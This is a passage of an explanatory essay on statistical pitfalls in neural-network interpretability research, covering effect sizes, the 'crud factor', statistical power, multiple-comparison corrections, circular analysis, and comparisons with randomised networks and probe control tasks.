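Suppose a unit's activation has a standard deviation of 1, and its true average is 0.01 higher on legal texts than on sports reports. With n texts of each kind, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n). Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z, and a z beyond about 1.96 in either direction counts as significant at the usual threshold. The table shows the results if the observed difference equals the true one.

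| Texts of each kind | Standard error | z | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.07 | −0.27 to 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.7 | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 7.1 | 0.007 to 0.013 |

With 100 texts of each kind the p-value is about 0.94, and with a million it is below one in 100 billion. The effect is equally trivial in both cases. Someone guessing from the unit's activation whether a text was legal or sporting would be right about 50.2 per cent of the time.

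The test is working correctly, because the null hypothesis is that the two averages are exactly equal, and they are not. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, argued for decades that such nulls are almost always false. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, calls the cause the "crud factor": in the social sciences "everything correlates to some extent with everything else", because people's traits share many causes in their genes and upbringing. He and David Lykken cross-tabulated 15 variables, such as birth order, religion and college plans, from a questionnaire completed by 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors. All 105 pairings were statistically significant. Meehl insists that these were stable facts about the students rather than flukes, though some were baffling.

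Meehl then imagines psychologists who draw a theory from one pot and a pair of variables from another, and pretend that the theory predicts a positive correlation between them. Suppose the average correlation in the field is 0.30. People in the upper half on one variable would then differ from those in the lower half by about half a standard deviation on the other. With 37 people in each half, which Meehl found to be typical, a test would detect this difference about 64 per cent of the time. The predicted direction has an even chance of being right, so a worthless theory would be confirmed about one time in three, rather than the one time in twenty expected from the significance threshold.

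Meehl limited his argument to correlations and excluded experiments in which the researcher controls the cause. His argument applies directly to recordings of a network. Legal texts and sports reports differ in length, punctuation and vocabulary, so even a unit that responds only to commas will distinguish them. Lykken thought Meehl was too cautious in excluding experiments, and for networks he was probably right. An ablation is an experiment, but removing any unit that is active and connected to the output will usually change the output at least slightly. Without noise, a single run is enough to show that the effect isn't zero, but a nonzero effect is almost no evidence that the unit matters.

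Meehl also noticed that more precise measurements make a theory in physics harder to confirm, because it predicts a number, but make a theory in psychology easier to confirm if it predicts only that two groups will differ. With enough data, such a theory is sure to pass if it has the direction right. Much of interpretability has the same problem as psychology. The claim "This unit has something to do with legal language" predicts a difference but not its size, so full access makes it easier to confirm.

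Trott compares tests of this kind to an experiment on whether an anvil is more likely than a feather to break a glass cup. Researchers learn nothing by rejecting the null, because nobody believed it. He would prefer that they test a null that a rival theory predicts. For the unit above, a rival theory might be that it responds to commas. That theory predicts no difference in its response to legal and sports texts with equal numbers of commas.

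### Neuroscience has the reverse problem

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers conventionally aim for 80 per cent. Button and colleagues (2013), in *Power failure*, found that the average neuroscience study falls far short of this. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, quotes their estimate that median power is between about 8 and 31 per cent. In his own simulated tests, power was 78 per cent with 16 observations in each group and 22 per cent with four.

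The obvious cost of low power is that studies miss real effects. A less obvious one is that the significant results become less trustworthy. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* gives the formula for the share of significant results that reflect a true effect:

share true = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

Here α is the significance threshold and R is the ratio of real effects to absent ones among those that researchers test. If one effect is real for every four that are not, R is 0.25. At that ratio and a threshold of 0.05, 80 per cent of significant results are true when power is 80 per cent, but only about half are when power is 21 per cent.

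Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. Suppose the true difference is 0.5 and the standard error is 0.4, which gives a power of about 24 per cent. Only observed differences above roughly 0.78 count as significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true difference by more than half.

Button and colleagues reported a median power of 21 per cent across 49 meta-analyses. In *Power-up*, Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the 730 studies behind that figure and found that power differed substantially between subfields. Power was extremely low in studies from meta-analyses that had found no effect, as expected, because a test has little chance of detecting an effect close to zero.

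A neuroscientist with few observations learns little from a nonsignificant result, while a network researcher with a million inputs learns little from a significant one. But network researchers sometimes have small samples too. Someone who writes thirty prompts by hand, or can train only five networks, should worry about statistical power just as the neuroscientist should.

### Asking how large the effect is

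One solution is to report the effect size with an interval around it. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls effect sizes the most important outcome of an empirical study, partly because other researchers can use them to plan their own studies and compare results. For the legal texts, an interval of 0.007 to 0.013 shows that the difference is real but negligible, while an interval of −0.27 to 0.29 shows that 100 texts leave its size and direction uncertain. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, a review of video game research, quotes a critic of a study of 37,000 people as saying that large samples should be used to make estimates more precise, "not to prove that cats equal dogs, p < 0.05".

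Psychologists often divide a difference by the standard deviation to compare studies that used different scales. This is riskier with networks, because the standard deviation depends on inputs the researcher chose. Prompts from a single narrow template vary little, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes the effect look large. A raw quantity, such as the fall in the probability of the right answer, is harder to inflate by accident.

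Researchers who need a yes-or-no answer can use a minimum-effect test, in which the null is that the effect is no larger than a threshold below which it would not matter. Meehl proposed something similar, replacing the single value of zero with a range. The attention head discussed earlier had an estimated effect of 0.06 on users' questions, with a standard error of 0.015. That estimate is 2.7 standard errors above a threshold of 0.02, so the effect is significant. It is only 0.7 standard errors above a threshold of 0.05, so it is not significant there, although it was easily significant against zero.

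The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the effect is at least as large as the threshold, in either direction, so rejecting it supports the claim that the effect is negligible. A researcher checks whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between minus the threshold and plus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 standard deviations, a researcher can conclude that the unit's preference is negligible from 10,000 or a million legal and sports texts, but not from a hundred. The p-value of 0.94 for the hundred texts might still tempt someone to say that there was no difference.

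Interpretability researchers often make claims that call for an equivalence test. The claim that a circuit accounts for a behaviour implies that the rest of the network hardly matters to that behaviour. Failing to find a significant effect of ablating the rest is poor evidence for this, since a test on a small enough sample would miss almost any effect. For the same reason, InterpBench's two indistinguishable methods need not be equally good. The weak point of both tests is the threshold, because no formula supplies it and a researcher who sets it after seeing the results can choose the verdict.

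Bordt and colleagues propose an alternative that goes further, treating an explanation as a descriptive statistic. Just as an average reduces a dataset to one number, an explanation in their scheme reduces a function, which may be an entire network, and a distribution of inputs to a few numbers. Sometimes it also takes one particular input. A network's error rate and a probe's output are both statistics in this sense. On a fixed, finite set of inputs, a researcher can often calculate such a statistic exactly and then has nothing to test.

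Bordt and colleagues ask for an interpretation (a clear link between the number and a question somebody has) instead of a test. They think many popular methods lack this link. For instance, several methods score how important each part of an input is to a network's decision, but their scores differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same "importance". The researchers do not expect benchmarks to solve this. They observe that nobody would run a contest to decide whether the mean or the median interprets distributions better, because people know which question each one answers. They say that mechanistic interpretability researchers, too, must still specify which concrete question a statistic answers after choosing it.

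*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this approach for descriptive claims but objects that many claims about networks concern interventions. The objection is only partly fair, because the effect of ablating a head is also a number that a researcher can calculate from the network and a set of inputs. Bordt and colleagues allow statistics that depend on the weights as well as the outputs, so this effect fits the approach. But most people ablate a head to learn its role, and calling the effect a descriptive statistic doesn't settle what it implies about that role.

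### Why the tests are still useful

These alternatives all still require statistical inference, because an interval rests on the same reasoning about repeated samples as a p-value. Researchers can do without both only if they have run every input that their claim covers, as with the 400 small sums. Such cases are rare outside toy problems. A claim about how a model does addition or refuses harmful requests also covers prompts that the researchers never tried. In *How does statistical analysis differ when analyzing the entire population* (2009), Gelman suggested treating even a complete population as a sample from a larger one that includes future cases, and a deployed model constantly receives new inputs.

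Statistical inference also takes less work for a network than for a brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the bootstrap, in which a researcher draws 400 prompts at random from the 400 they have, allowing repeats, recalculates the result, and repeats the process about a thousand times. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. The researcher can reuse stored activations, so the network does not have to run again. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. This exemption covers much of what Olah and Jermyn were defending.

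The more serious weakness is that all these calculations assume a random sample, while researchers usually write their prompts themselves or generate them from a template. Opinion polls show how much this can matter, because their estimates can be checked against election results. Gelman reports that the errors of state polls in the United States have been about twice as large as their standard errors implied. Network researchers can ask a colleague to write a second set of addition questions without seeing the first, and run the ablation again the same day. If the head's measured effect is 0.06 on one set and 0.01 on the other, the interval of 0.03 to 0.09 was too narrow for a claim about addition.

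## Multiple comparisons and selecting units from a complete record

Researchers who record a whole network usually test every unit and report the ones that stand out, so they have the same multiple comparisons problem as researchers who scan brains.

### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon into an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen, a rough sign of neural activity, in thousands of small cubes called voxels. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations for 10 seconds at a time, with 12 seconds of rest in between, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested whether the signal in each voxel was higher during the photographs than during rest.

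With a threshold of 0.001 and no correction for the number of tests, 16 of the 8,064 voxels were significant, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight if the noise met the test's assumptions. The noise probably did not meet them, because the analysis did not account for correlation between successive images, which tends to make such tests too lenient. With either of two standard corrections, no voxel was significant, even when the researchers raised the permitted error rate from 5 to 25 per cent.

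In the journal version, which has the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that between 60 and 75 per cent of imaging articles from 2008 in each of five journals had used a correction for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, 9 out of 42 posters had. Many researchers instead used a stricter threshold and ignored very small clusters. Bennett and colleagues object that researchers used the same cut-offs for 15,000 voxels as for 45,000, so a reader could not tell how many results were likely to be false.

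Researchers who corrected for multiple comparisons could still get too many false positives. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) analysed scans of 499 healthy people at rest as if they had been performing a task, and ran 3 million group analyses. Every "activation" was therefore false, and with a correction set at 5 per cent, about 5 per cent of analyses should have contained one. Corrections for single voxels stayed within this limit, but corrections for whole clusters exceeded it. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), an earlier version of the study, reports error rates of up to 60 per cent for clusters.

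Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, trace this to two assumptions in the cluster method: that the correlation between voxels fades with distance along a bell curve, and that scans are equally smooth all over the brain. In real scans the correlation reaches further, so large clusters turn up by chance more often than the method allowed for. The error was worst when researchers formed clusters using a loose threshold of 0.01. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, a reply to the study, argues that this weakness was already well known and did not affect stricter thresholds. In *Errata for Cluster failure*, Eklund and colleagues narrowed their conclusion to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results. They later estimated that at least 10 per cent of 23,000 published studies, or some 2,300, had used the loose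 threshold.

### Correcting for 36,864 tests

GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons, 3,072 in each of its 12 layers. Suppose a researcher tests whether each neuron's average activation differs between questions and statements, when in fact none does. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about 1,843 neurons will still pass the test.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/36,864, or about 1.4 in a million. It controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, and 36,864 probabilities of 0.05/36,864 add up to 0.05.

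The correction makes the test miss more real effects. A difference must now be about 4.8 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to count as significant. A neuron with a true difference of three standard errors would pass the ordinary test about 85 per cent of the time but the corrected one only about 3 per cent of the time. This is a real problem for neuroscientists, because adding subjects is expensive. In a network, using four times as many inputs would halve the standard error, and the same neuron would then pass the corrected test about 88 per cent of the time.

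The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The researcher first chooses a rate, such as 5 per cent, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The limit for each p-value is its rank divided by the number of tests, times the chosen rate. The researcher finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. The table shows this for ten neurons.

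| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7–10 | 0.21 or more | 0.035–0.050 | No | No |

Six of the ten neurons pass without a correction, five pass under Benjamini-Hochberg, and only the first passes under Bonferroni. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the fourth is accepted despite missing its own limit because the fifth is within its limit. This makes sense because a cutoff of 0.024 would produce about 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 false positives among ten neurons with no real difference, or about 5 per cent of the five accepted.

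If 1,000 of the 36,864 neurons pass, the effective threshold is about 0.0014, a thousand times looser than Bonferroni's, and about 50 of the 1,000 may be false. That is acceptable for a list of neurons to investigate further, but not for a paper about one neuron on the list. When no effect is real, every result that passes is a false positive, so the false share is 100 per cent whenever anything passes. The procedure can then keep the average share at 5 per cent only by letting nothing through 95 per cent of the time, which makes its guarantee as strict as Bonferroni's. The salmon's results did not survive either kind of correction.

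### What correlation does

Neurons in a network are correlated, partly because they share inputs from earlier layers and partly because researchers test them on the same texts. Bonferroni's guarantee holds whatever the correlation, but the correction becomes stricter than necessary. In the extreme case where all 3,072 neurons in each layer were copies of one another, there would be only 12 different tests, one per layer, and a threshold of 0.05/12, or about 0.004, would be enough.

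Correlated tests also tend to produce false positives together. With the 12 groups of copies and no correction, the average number of false positives is still 1,843, but 54 per cent of studies would have none and the rest would have at least 3,072. The 5 per cent in Benjamini-Hochberg is an average over many studies, and correlation makes individual studies stray further from it. The standard proof covers only independent tests and some forms of positive correlation. A later version of the procedure by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers every form of correlation, but for 36,864 tests it makes the limits about 11 times stricter.

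A permutation test, which shuffles labels as in the example of faces and houses, handles correlation better. After each shuffle, the researcher records the largest difference in any neuron's activation between "questions" and "statements". After a thousand shuffles, the threshold is the value that only 5 per cent of these largest differences exceed. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, so the threshold reflects the correlation between neurons. Eklund and colleagues found that permutation tests had the intended error rate whenever they compared two groups of people, but not always when they tested a single group against zero. For a network, the researcher can do the whole calculation with stored activations.

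### A search without a boundary

A brain scan contains a fixed number of voxels, so researchers can agree on how many tests to correct for. In a neural network, the number of tests depends on which units the researcher chooses to test. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons, but it also has 144 attention heads. A researcher who suspects that heads work in groups could test 10,296 pairs or about 481 million sets of five. They could also train a sparse autoencoder and test its features, then train a larger one if none fits.

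The multiple comparisons problem is worse for directions, because there are infinitely many of them. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and a researcher can adjust the weights until the combination separates two groups of texts. With 300 texts and 3,072 neurons in a layer, some direction will almost always separate the groups perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the texts at random. A Bonferroni correction doesn't help, because dividing 0.05 by an infinite number of comparisons leaves a threshold of zero.

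The researcher also chooses the concept, the wording of the prompts, the layer and the measure of success, and may try several of each before anything works. Brain researchers have some of this freedom too, but testing each new idea usually takes scanner time. A network researcher can try a hundred ideas in an afternoon and remember only the one that worked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that when the evidence cannot separate rival explanations, the risk of finding a spurious one grows with the size and complexity of the set the researcher searches.

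### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Even when a selected unit has a real effect, the data used to select it will usually exaggerate that effect. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed this problem because some published correlations looked too high. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between brain activity and distress at social rejection, and another reported 0.96 for proneness to anxiety.

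Such numbers are suspicious because neither measurement is very repeatable. If a personality test correlates 0.8 with itself on a second occasion and a brain measurement 0.7, we should not expect the correlation between them to exceed √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, even if the underlying traits match perfectly. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations. More than half of those who replied had chosen voxels because they correlated strongly with the trait, then reported the strength of that correlation from the same scans. This favours voxels in which noise pushed the correlation up.

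In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call using the same data for selection and testing "double dipping". In a simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a region responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. If researchers define the region as the voxels where A exceeds D, they favour voxels in which noise raised A, so A also appears to exceed B in the same data (p < 0.01). The false difference disappears when researchers define the region with independent data.

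Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. The arithmetic supports him, because a correlation must reach about 0.80 to be significant at p < 0.001 with 13 people but only about 0.10 with 1,000.

A network adds no noise of its own, but the choice of inputs has the same effect. Suppose again that none of the 36,864 neurons distinguishes questions from statements, and treat the neurons as independent. With 100 texts of each kind, the most extreme neuron will typically show a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which many people would find impressive. The difference falls to about 0.06 with 10,000 texts of each kind. Rerunning the network on the same texts would not expose the error because the activations would be identical, whereas a neuroscientist who repeated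 an experiment with the same pictures would at least get fresh noise.

### Confirming on fresh inputs

A simple remedy is to search one set of inputs freely, write down the candidates, and test them on inputs that played no part in the search. Bennett and colleagues mention this option for brain scans, defining a region with half the data and testing it with the other half, but each half is then a smaller sample. A network researcher can usually collect more text instead.

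If no unit has a real effect and each set of inputs is independent of the others, the number of survivors falls quickly.

| Tests passed at 0.05 | Units still left by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,843 |
| 2 | 92 |
| 3 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 |

Requiring the difference to have the same direction each time would cut the 92 to 46. But four rounds still leave about a one in five chance of at least one false positive, compared with one in twenty under Bonferroni. They also discard real effects, since a unit with an 80 per cent chance of passing each round has only a 41 per cent chance of passing all four. Testing the 1,843 candidates once on a large fresh set, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/1,843, is usually more efficient. A researcher who takes only one candidate forward can use 0.05 without correction.

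A researcher who tests candidates on fresh inputs has to correct only for the number of candidates tested there, whether they came from 36,864 neurons, 481 million sets of heads or infinitely many directions. For this reason fresh inputs are a better safeguard than any correction applied to the original search, though a long list of candidates still needs correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers who cannot get more data, such as those with a fixed set of hospital records, still have to correct for the search or set some records aside before it begins. If a researcher sees a candidate fail, adjusts the search and tries again on the same confirmation set, that set has become part of the search and is no longer fresh.

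Neither safeguard removes trivial effects. The negligible preference for legal texts discussed earlier was about seven standard errors from zero with a million texts of each kind. It would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction, and again in a new sample of the same size.

Fresh inputs also fail to expose a confound that they all share. Suppose a researcher looks for neurons that respond to deception, and every deceptive prompt comes from a template that begins with "Pretend". A neuron that responds to that word will pass however many rounds of fresh prompts the researcher runs. Templates make this mistake easy because they supply unlimited fresh prompts that share the same wording. To detect the confound, the researcher has to use different kinds of prompts, such as deceptive prompts without "Pretend" and honest ones with it.

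Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use fresh images to check descriptions of neurons in image networks. Their method proposes concepts based on the 20 images that activate a neuron most, then uses an image generator to make new pictures of each concept. For one neuron, it proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". New pictures of curly coats activated the neuron 98 per cent of the time, but pictures of beards did so only 26 per cent of the time. Across one network, concepts from this method activated their neurons about 86 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for the best earlier method. Some of that gap is expected, because the method leaves out neurons without a distinct response and concepts that fail the check. Ji and colleagues concede that the generator's own training data may influence the pictures. If the generator nearly always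 draws curly coats on dogs, the new pictures can't show whether the neuron responds to the coat or the dog.

### How network studies handle it

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They divided the neurons of image networks into clusters, using either the weights or the correlations between activations, and tested whether these clusters were more specialised than random groups. They compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, for instance by deleting each group and measuring the loss of performance. A cluster that beat all 19 would rank first of 20, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time, so no single cluster could remain significant after correction for many clusters. They therefore combined the ranks into one p-value for each network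 and corrected across the types of network, clustering methods and measures.

They found that clusters were disproportionately likely to be important, though not always more important than random groups on average. The design suits a claim about clusters in general and keeps the number of tests small, but it does not identify which clusters are special. The formula for combining the ranks also assumes that the ranks are independent, which is doubtful for clusters in the same network.

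Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, needed a much stricter correction because they made a claim about individual neurons. They studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, on four hospital tasks. For each task, they searched all 2,304 neurons for the one most closely tied to a single type of diagnosis. They calculated one p-value for how highly the neuron ranked among all neurons for that diagnosis, and another for how far it favoured that diagnosis over others. They multiplied the smaller of the two by twice the number of neuron-diagnosis pairs. The best neuron was significant in two of the four tasks.

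The ranking could not have contributed to either success. Even the top neuron of 2,304 has a p-value of 1/2,304, which the correction raises above 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that the preference for one diagnosis effectively decides the result. That part of the test assumes that a neuron's scores for different diagnoses are independent, but they also acknowledge that the diagnostic codes form a hierarchy and that many are related. The corrected p-value of about two in a million for their best neuron is therefore less reliable than it looks. Testing only that neuron on new patients, and shuffling the labels to get the p-value, would avoid both the large correction and the independence assumption.

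In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) proposed labels for 64 neurons in a scene-recognition network, then downloaded new images for each label. In a subset containing most of these images, 32 neurons responded to at least 80 per cent of the images for their label. On the remaining images, 29 of the 32 responded significantly more strongly to their own label than to others (p < 0.05). The paper reports no correction for multiple comparisons, but correcting the published p-values for 32 tests would change little. Bonferroni would leave 26 neurons significant, and Benjamini-Hochberg would leave all 29.

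The labels are a bigger worry. The neuron labelled "fence" easily passes Bonferroni correction, but its median activation was 3.07 on pictures of fences and 1.61 on pictures of other things. It tends to respond more strongly to fences, which is a much weaker claim than saying it detects them. Six neurons share the label "snowy mountain", so the 32 results are not 32 separate discoveries.

Some researchers have borrowed a neuroscience method that avoids significance thresholds. To find the "language network" in a person's brain, neuroscientists use a localizer. The person reads sentences and lists of made-up words in the scanner, and the researchers keep the places that respond more to the sentences. The version for language models ranks units by their preference for sentences and keeps a fixed share, such as the top 1 per cent. In a model with 36,864 neurons, this selects 369 even if no neuron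 has a real preference, so the selection is not evidence that a language network exists. Researchers need a separate experiment for that, such as comparing the damage from deleting the 369 neurons with the damage from deleting 369 others.

A localizer can also select units because of a confound. Language models split made-up words into more tokens than ordinary words, so a neuron that responds to whole-word tokens could be included in the "language network" even if it doesn't respond to grammar or meaning. Repeating the test with new sentences and new made-up words would select it again.

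## Comparing a trained network with randomised networks

The neuron that responds to whole-word tokens would pass every test described so far, because its preference for sentences is large, repeatable and far above chance. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights would expose the problem. That network receives the same tokens, so it would also contain units that prefer sentences to made-up words, although nobody would call those units a language network.

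"Better than chance" is a weak comparison because chance means having no information at all. A probe that classifies film reviews as positive or negative is right half the time by guessing, and almost any trace of which words a review contains will let it do better. Beating 50 per cent therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything about sentiment. A null model gives a stricter comparison. Researchers keep the network's architecture (its layers and the pattern of connections between them) but destroy what it learned, usually by replacing the weights with random numbers, and then rerun the whole analysis. Training can't explain any result that still appears.

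Neuroscientists cannot build a control brain that has the same anatomy without the effects of experience. Newborn animals come closest, but evolution has already shaped their wiring. The dead salmon was a useful null model for the scanner and the statistics, but it had no neural activity, so it couldn't show what a working but untrained brain would produce.

### Saliency maps that survive random weights

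A saliency map marks the parts of an image that matter to a network's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a tiny network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so the map changes whenever the weights do. Guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by setting negative values to zero during the backward pass from the output to the image.

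In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even after the whole network was random, so they can't help anyone work out what the network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape was now unrelated to its label.

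Inspecting the maps by eye made the problem harder to notice. With two other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the positive and negative values in the map no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to those from some of the methods.

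*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of such a test depends on the images. The images in its experiments contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and one network learned to identify the shape while another learned to identify the digit. Guided backpropagation passed this time, because it highlighted the right object for each network and its maps looked different from those of a random network. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because if an image contains only one object, a map of its edges will look like a good explanation whatever the network has learned. Comparing two trained networks is also more informative than comparing a trained network with a random one, because it tests whether the map depends on the particular task rather than on training in general.

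### Turning the comparison into a test

Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turned the comparison with random networks into a significance test. A researcher first chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. They then create B null networks, repeat the analysis on each, including training a new probe, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed score) / (B + 1)

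If the trained network's score came from the same distribution as the null scores, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself, so the p-value cannot be zero. If 3 of 100 null networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks. Two used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and the third used Pythia-160m, a small open model. For the third task, they randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers the model looks up for each token before the first layer.

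| What the probe predicts | Model | Layers that beat the randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | None |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Final layers |

Every BERT layer predicted sentiment far better than chance, but all of them failed the new test. At the usual threshold of 0.05, this means that at least 5 of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer. The later layers came closer to passing.

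The results for places depend heavily on the choice of comparison. The probe's score was R², the share of the variation in coordinates that it could predict. Pythia's embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. After the embeddings had passed through random layers, R² was still about 0.38. The trained model's final layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, but these standard deviations measure how much random networks differ from one another, which may be very little. The paper describes the improvement as slight.

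These results come from a revised version of the paper, which used 100 null networks for each task. The first version, from December 2025, used 20 and reached the same conclusions. It also gave the R² of Pythia's embeddings as 0.12 but reported that random layers reduced it to 0.38, which is impossible. The revision corrects the 0.12 to 0.45.

### How many null networks are enough

With B null networks, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/(B + 1), which occurs when the trained network beats all of them. This minimum is about 0.048 with 20 null networks, just low enough for a single test at 0.05, and about 0.0099 with 100.

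This limit becomes a problem when researchers run many tests. If they test each of BERT's 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. With 100 null networks, no layer could pass, however high its score. The smallest possible p-value, 1/(B + 1), must be no more than 0.05/12, so researchers would need at least 239 null networks. To test the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 Small, they would need 737,279. If analysing one network took ten seconds, 239 networks would take 40 minutes and 737,279 would take 85 days.

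One way to avoid this is to pool the scores of different neurons. Twenty random copies of GPT-2 Small contain 737,280 neurons, which seems to be just enough. But the scores of neurons in one network are correlated. If one random network in 50 produced hundreds of unusually high scores, a researcher who made only 20 networks would have none of these in the sample about two times in three. Pooling also requires that neurons in different layers would have similar scores without training, which the researcher would have to check.

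Comparing the largest scores, as in the permutation test described earlier, is safer. The researcher puts the scores from all layers on a common scale, then records the highest score in each null network. A neuron in the trained network passes if no more than 4 of 100 null networks contain a score at least as high. But a neuron with a real, moderately strong effect can fail if null networks often contain one extreme score by chance.

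Méloux and colleagues point out that many null models take little compute. Networks with random weights need no training, and shuffling labels or rotating stored activations doesn't require running the network again. Null models that have to be trained, such as networks trained on shuffled labels, take more compute. Training them is affordable for a small image classifier, but hardly anyone could afford to train even 20 control versions of a large language model.

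### Random labels for probes

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* because a probe is itself trained, so its accuracy depends partly on how well it can learn. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as earlier researchers had.

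*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which could memorise that "walk" is a verb without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. To make a control task, researchers assign every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and use that label wherever the word appears, so "walk" might always be an adjective. The probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97 per cent on the real task and 92 on the control has a selectivity of 5 points. Another that scores 95 and 70 has a selectivity of 25 points, and is better evidence about the network despite its lower accuracy.

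*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task as random labels for the inputs, but each word must also keep the same label throughout. If "walk" received a new random label every time, memorising labels would not help on new text, and researchers would again be comparing the probe with chance. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used this weaker kind of control for geographical data, shuffling the target values ten times and averaging the results. Its controls can show that a model's activations contain some information about places, but Pythia's random layers would pass the same test.

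Hewitt and Liang found that, for labelling parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with several layers and were more selective. On a harder grammatical task, the probes with several layers were more accurate, and researchers could make them more selective with little loss of accuracy.

Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this after its probing method reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. That made it look like the least selective method, although another test in the same paper had shown the opposite. The objection is sound because the control labels depend on which word is present, so they are easier to learn from a network whose activations identify words clearly. Low selectivity may therefore reflect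 the network as well as the probe.

A control task is most useful when its labels preserve the shortcut researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into a run without reasoning will produce the right answer. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising an activation's position in the reasoning. One control gives all activations from the same position a single random label, to measure how well a probe can do from position alone. The other shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position.

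The score in this study is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. For all 50 probes, it was higher on the real labels than on the second control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so the probes must have used more than position.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

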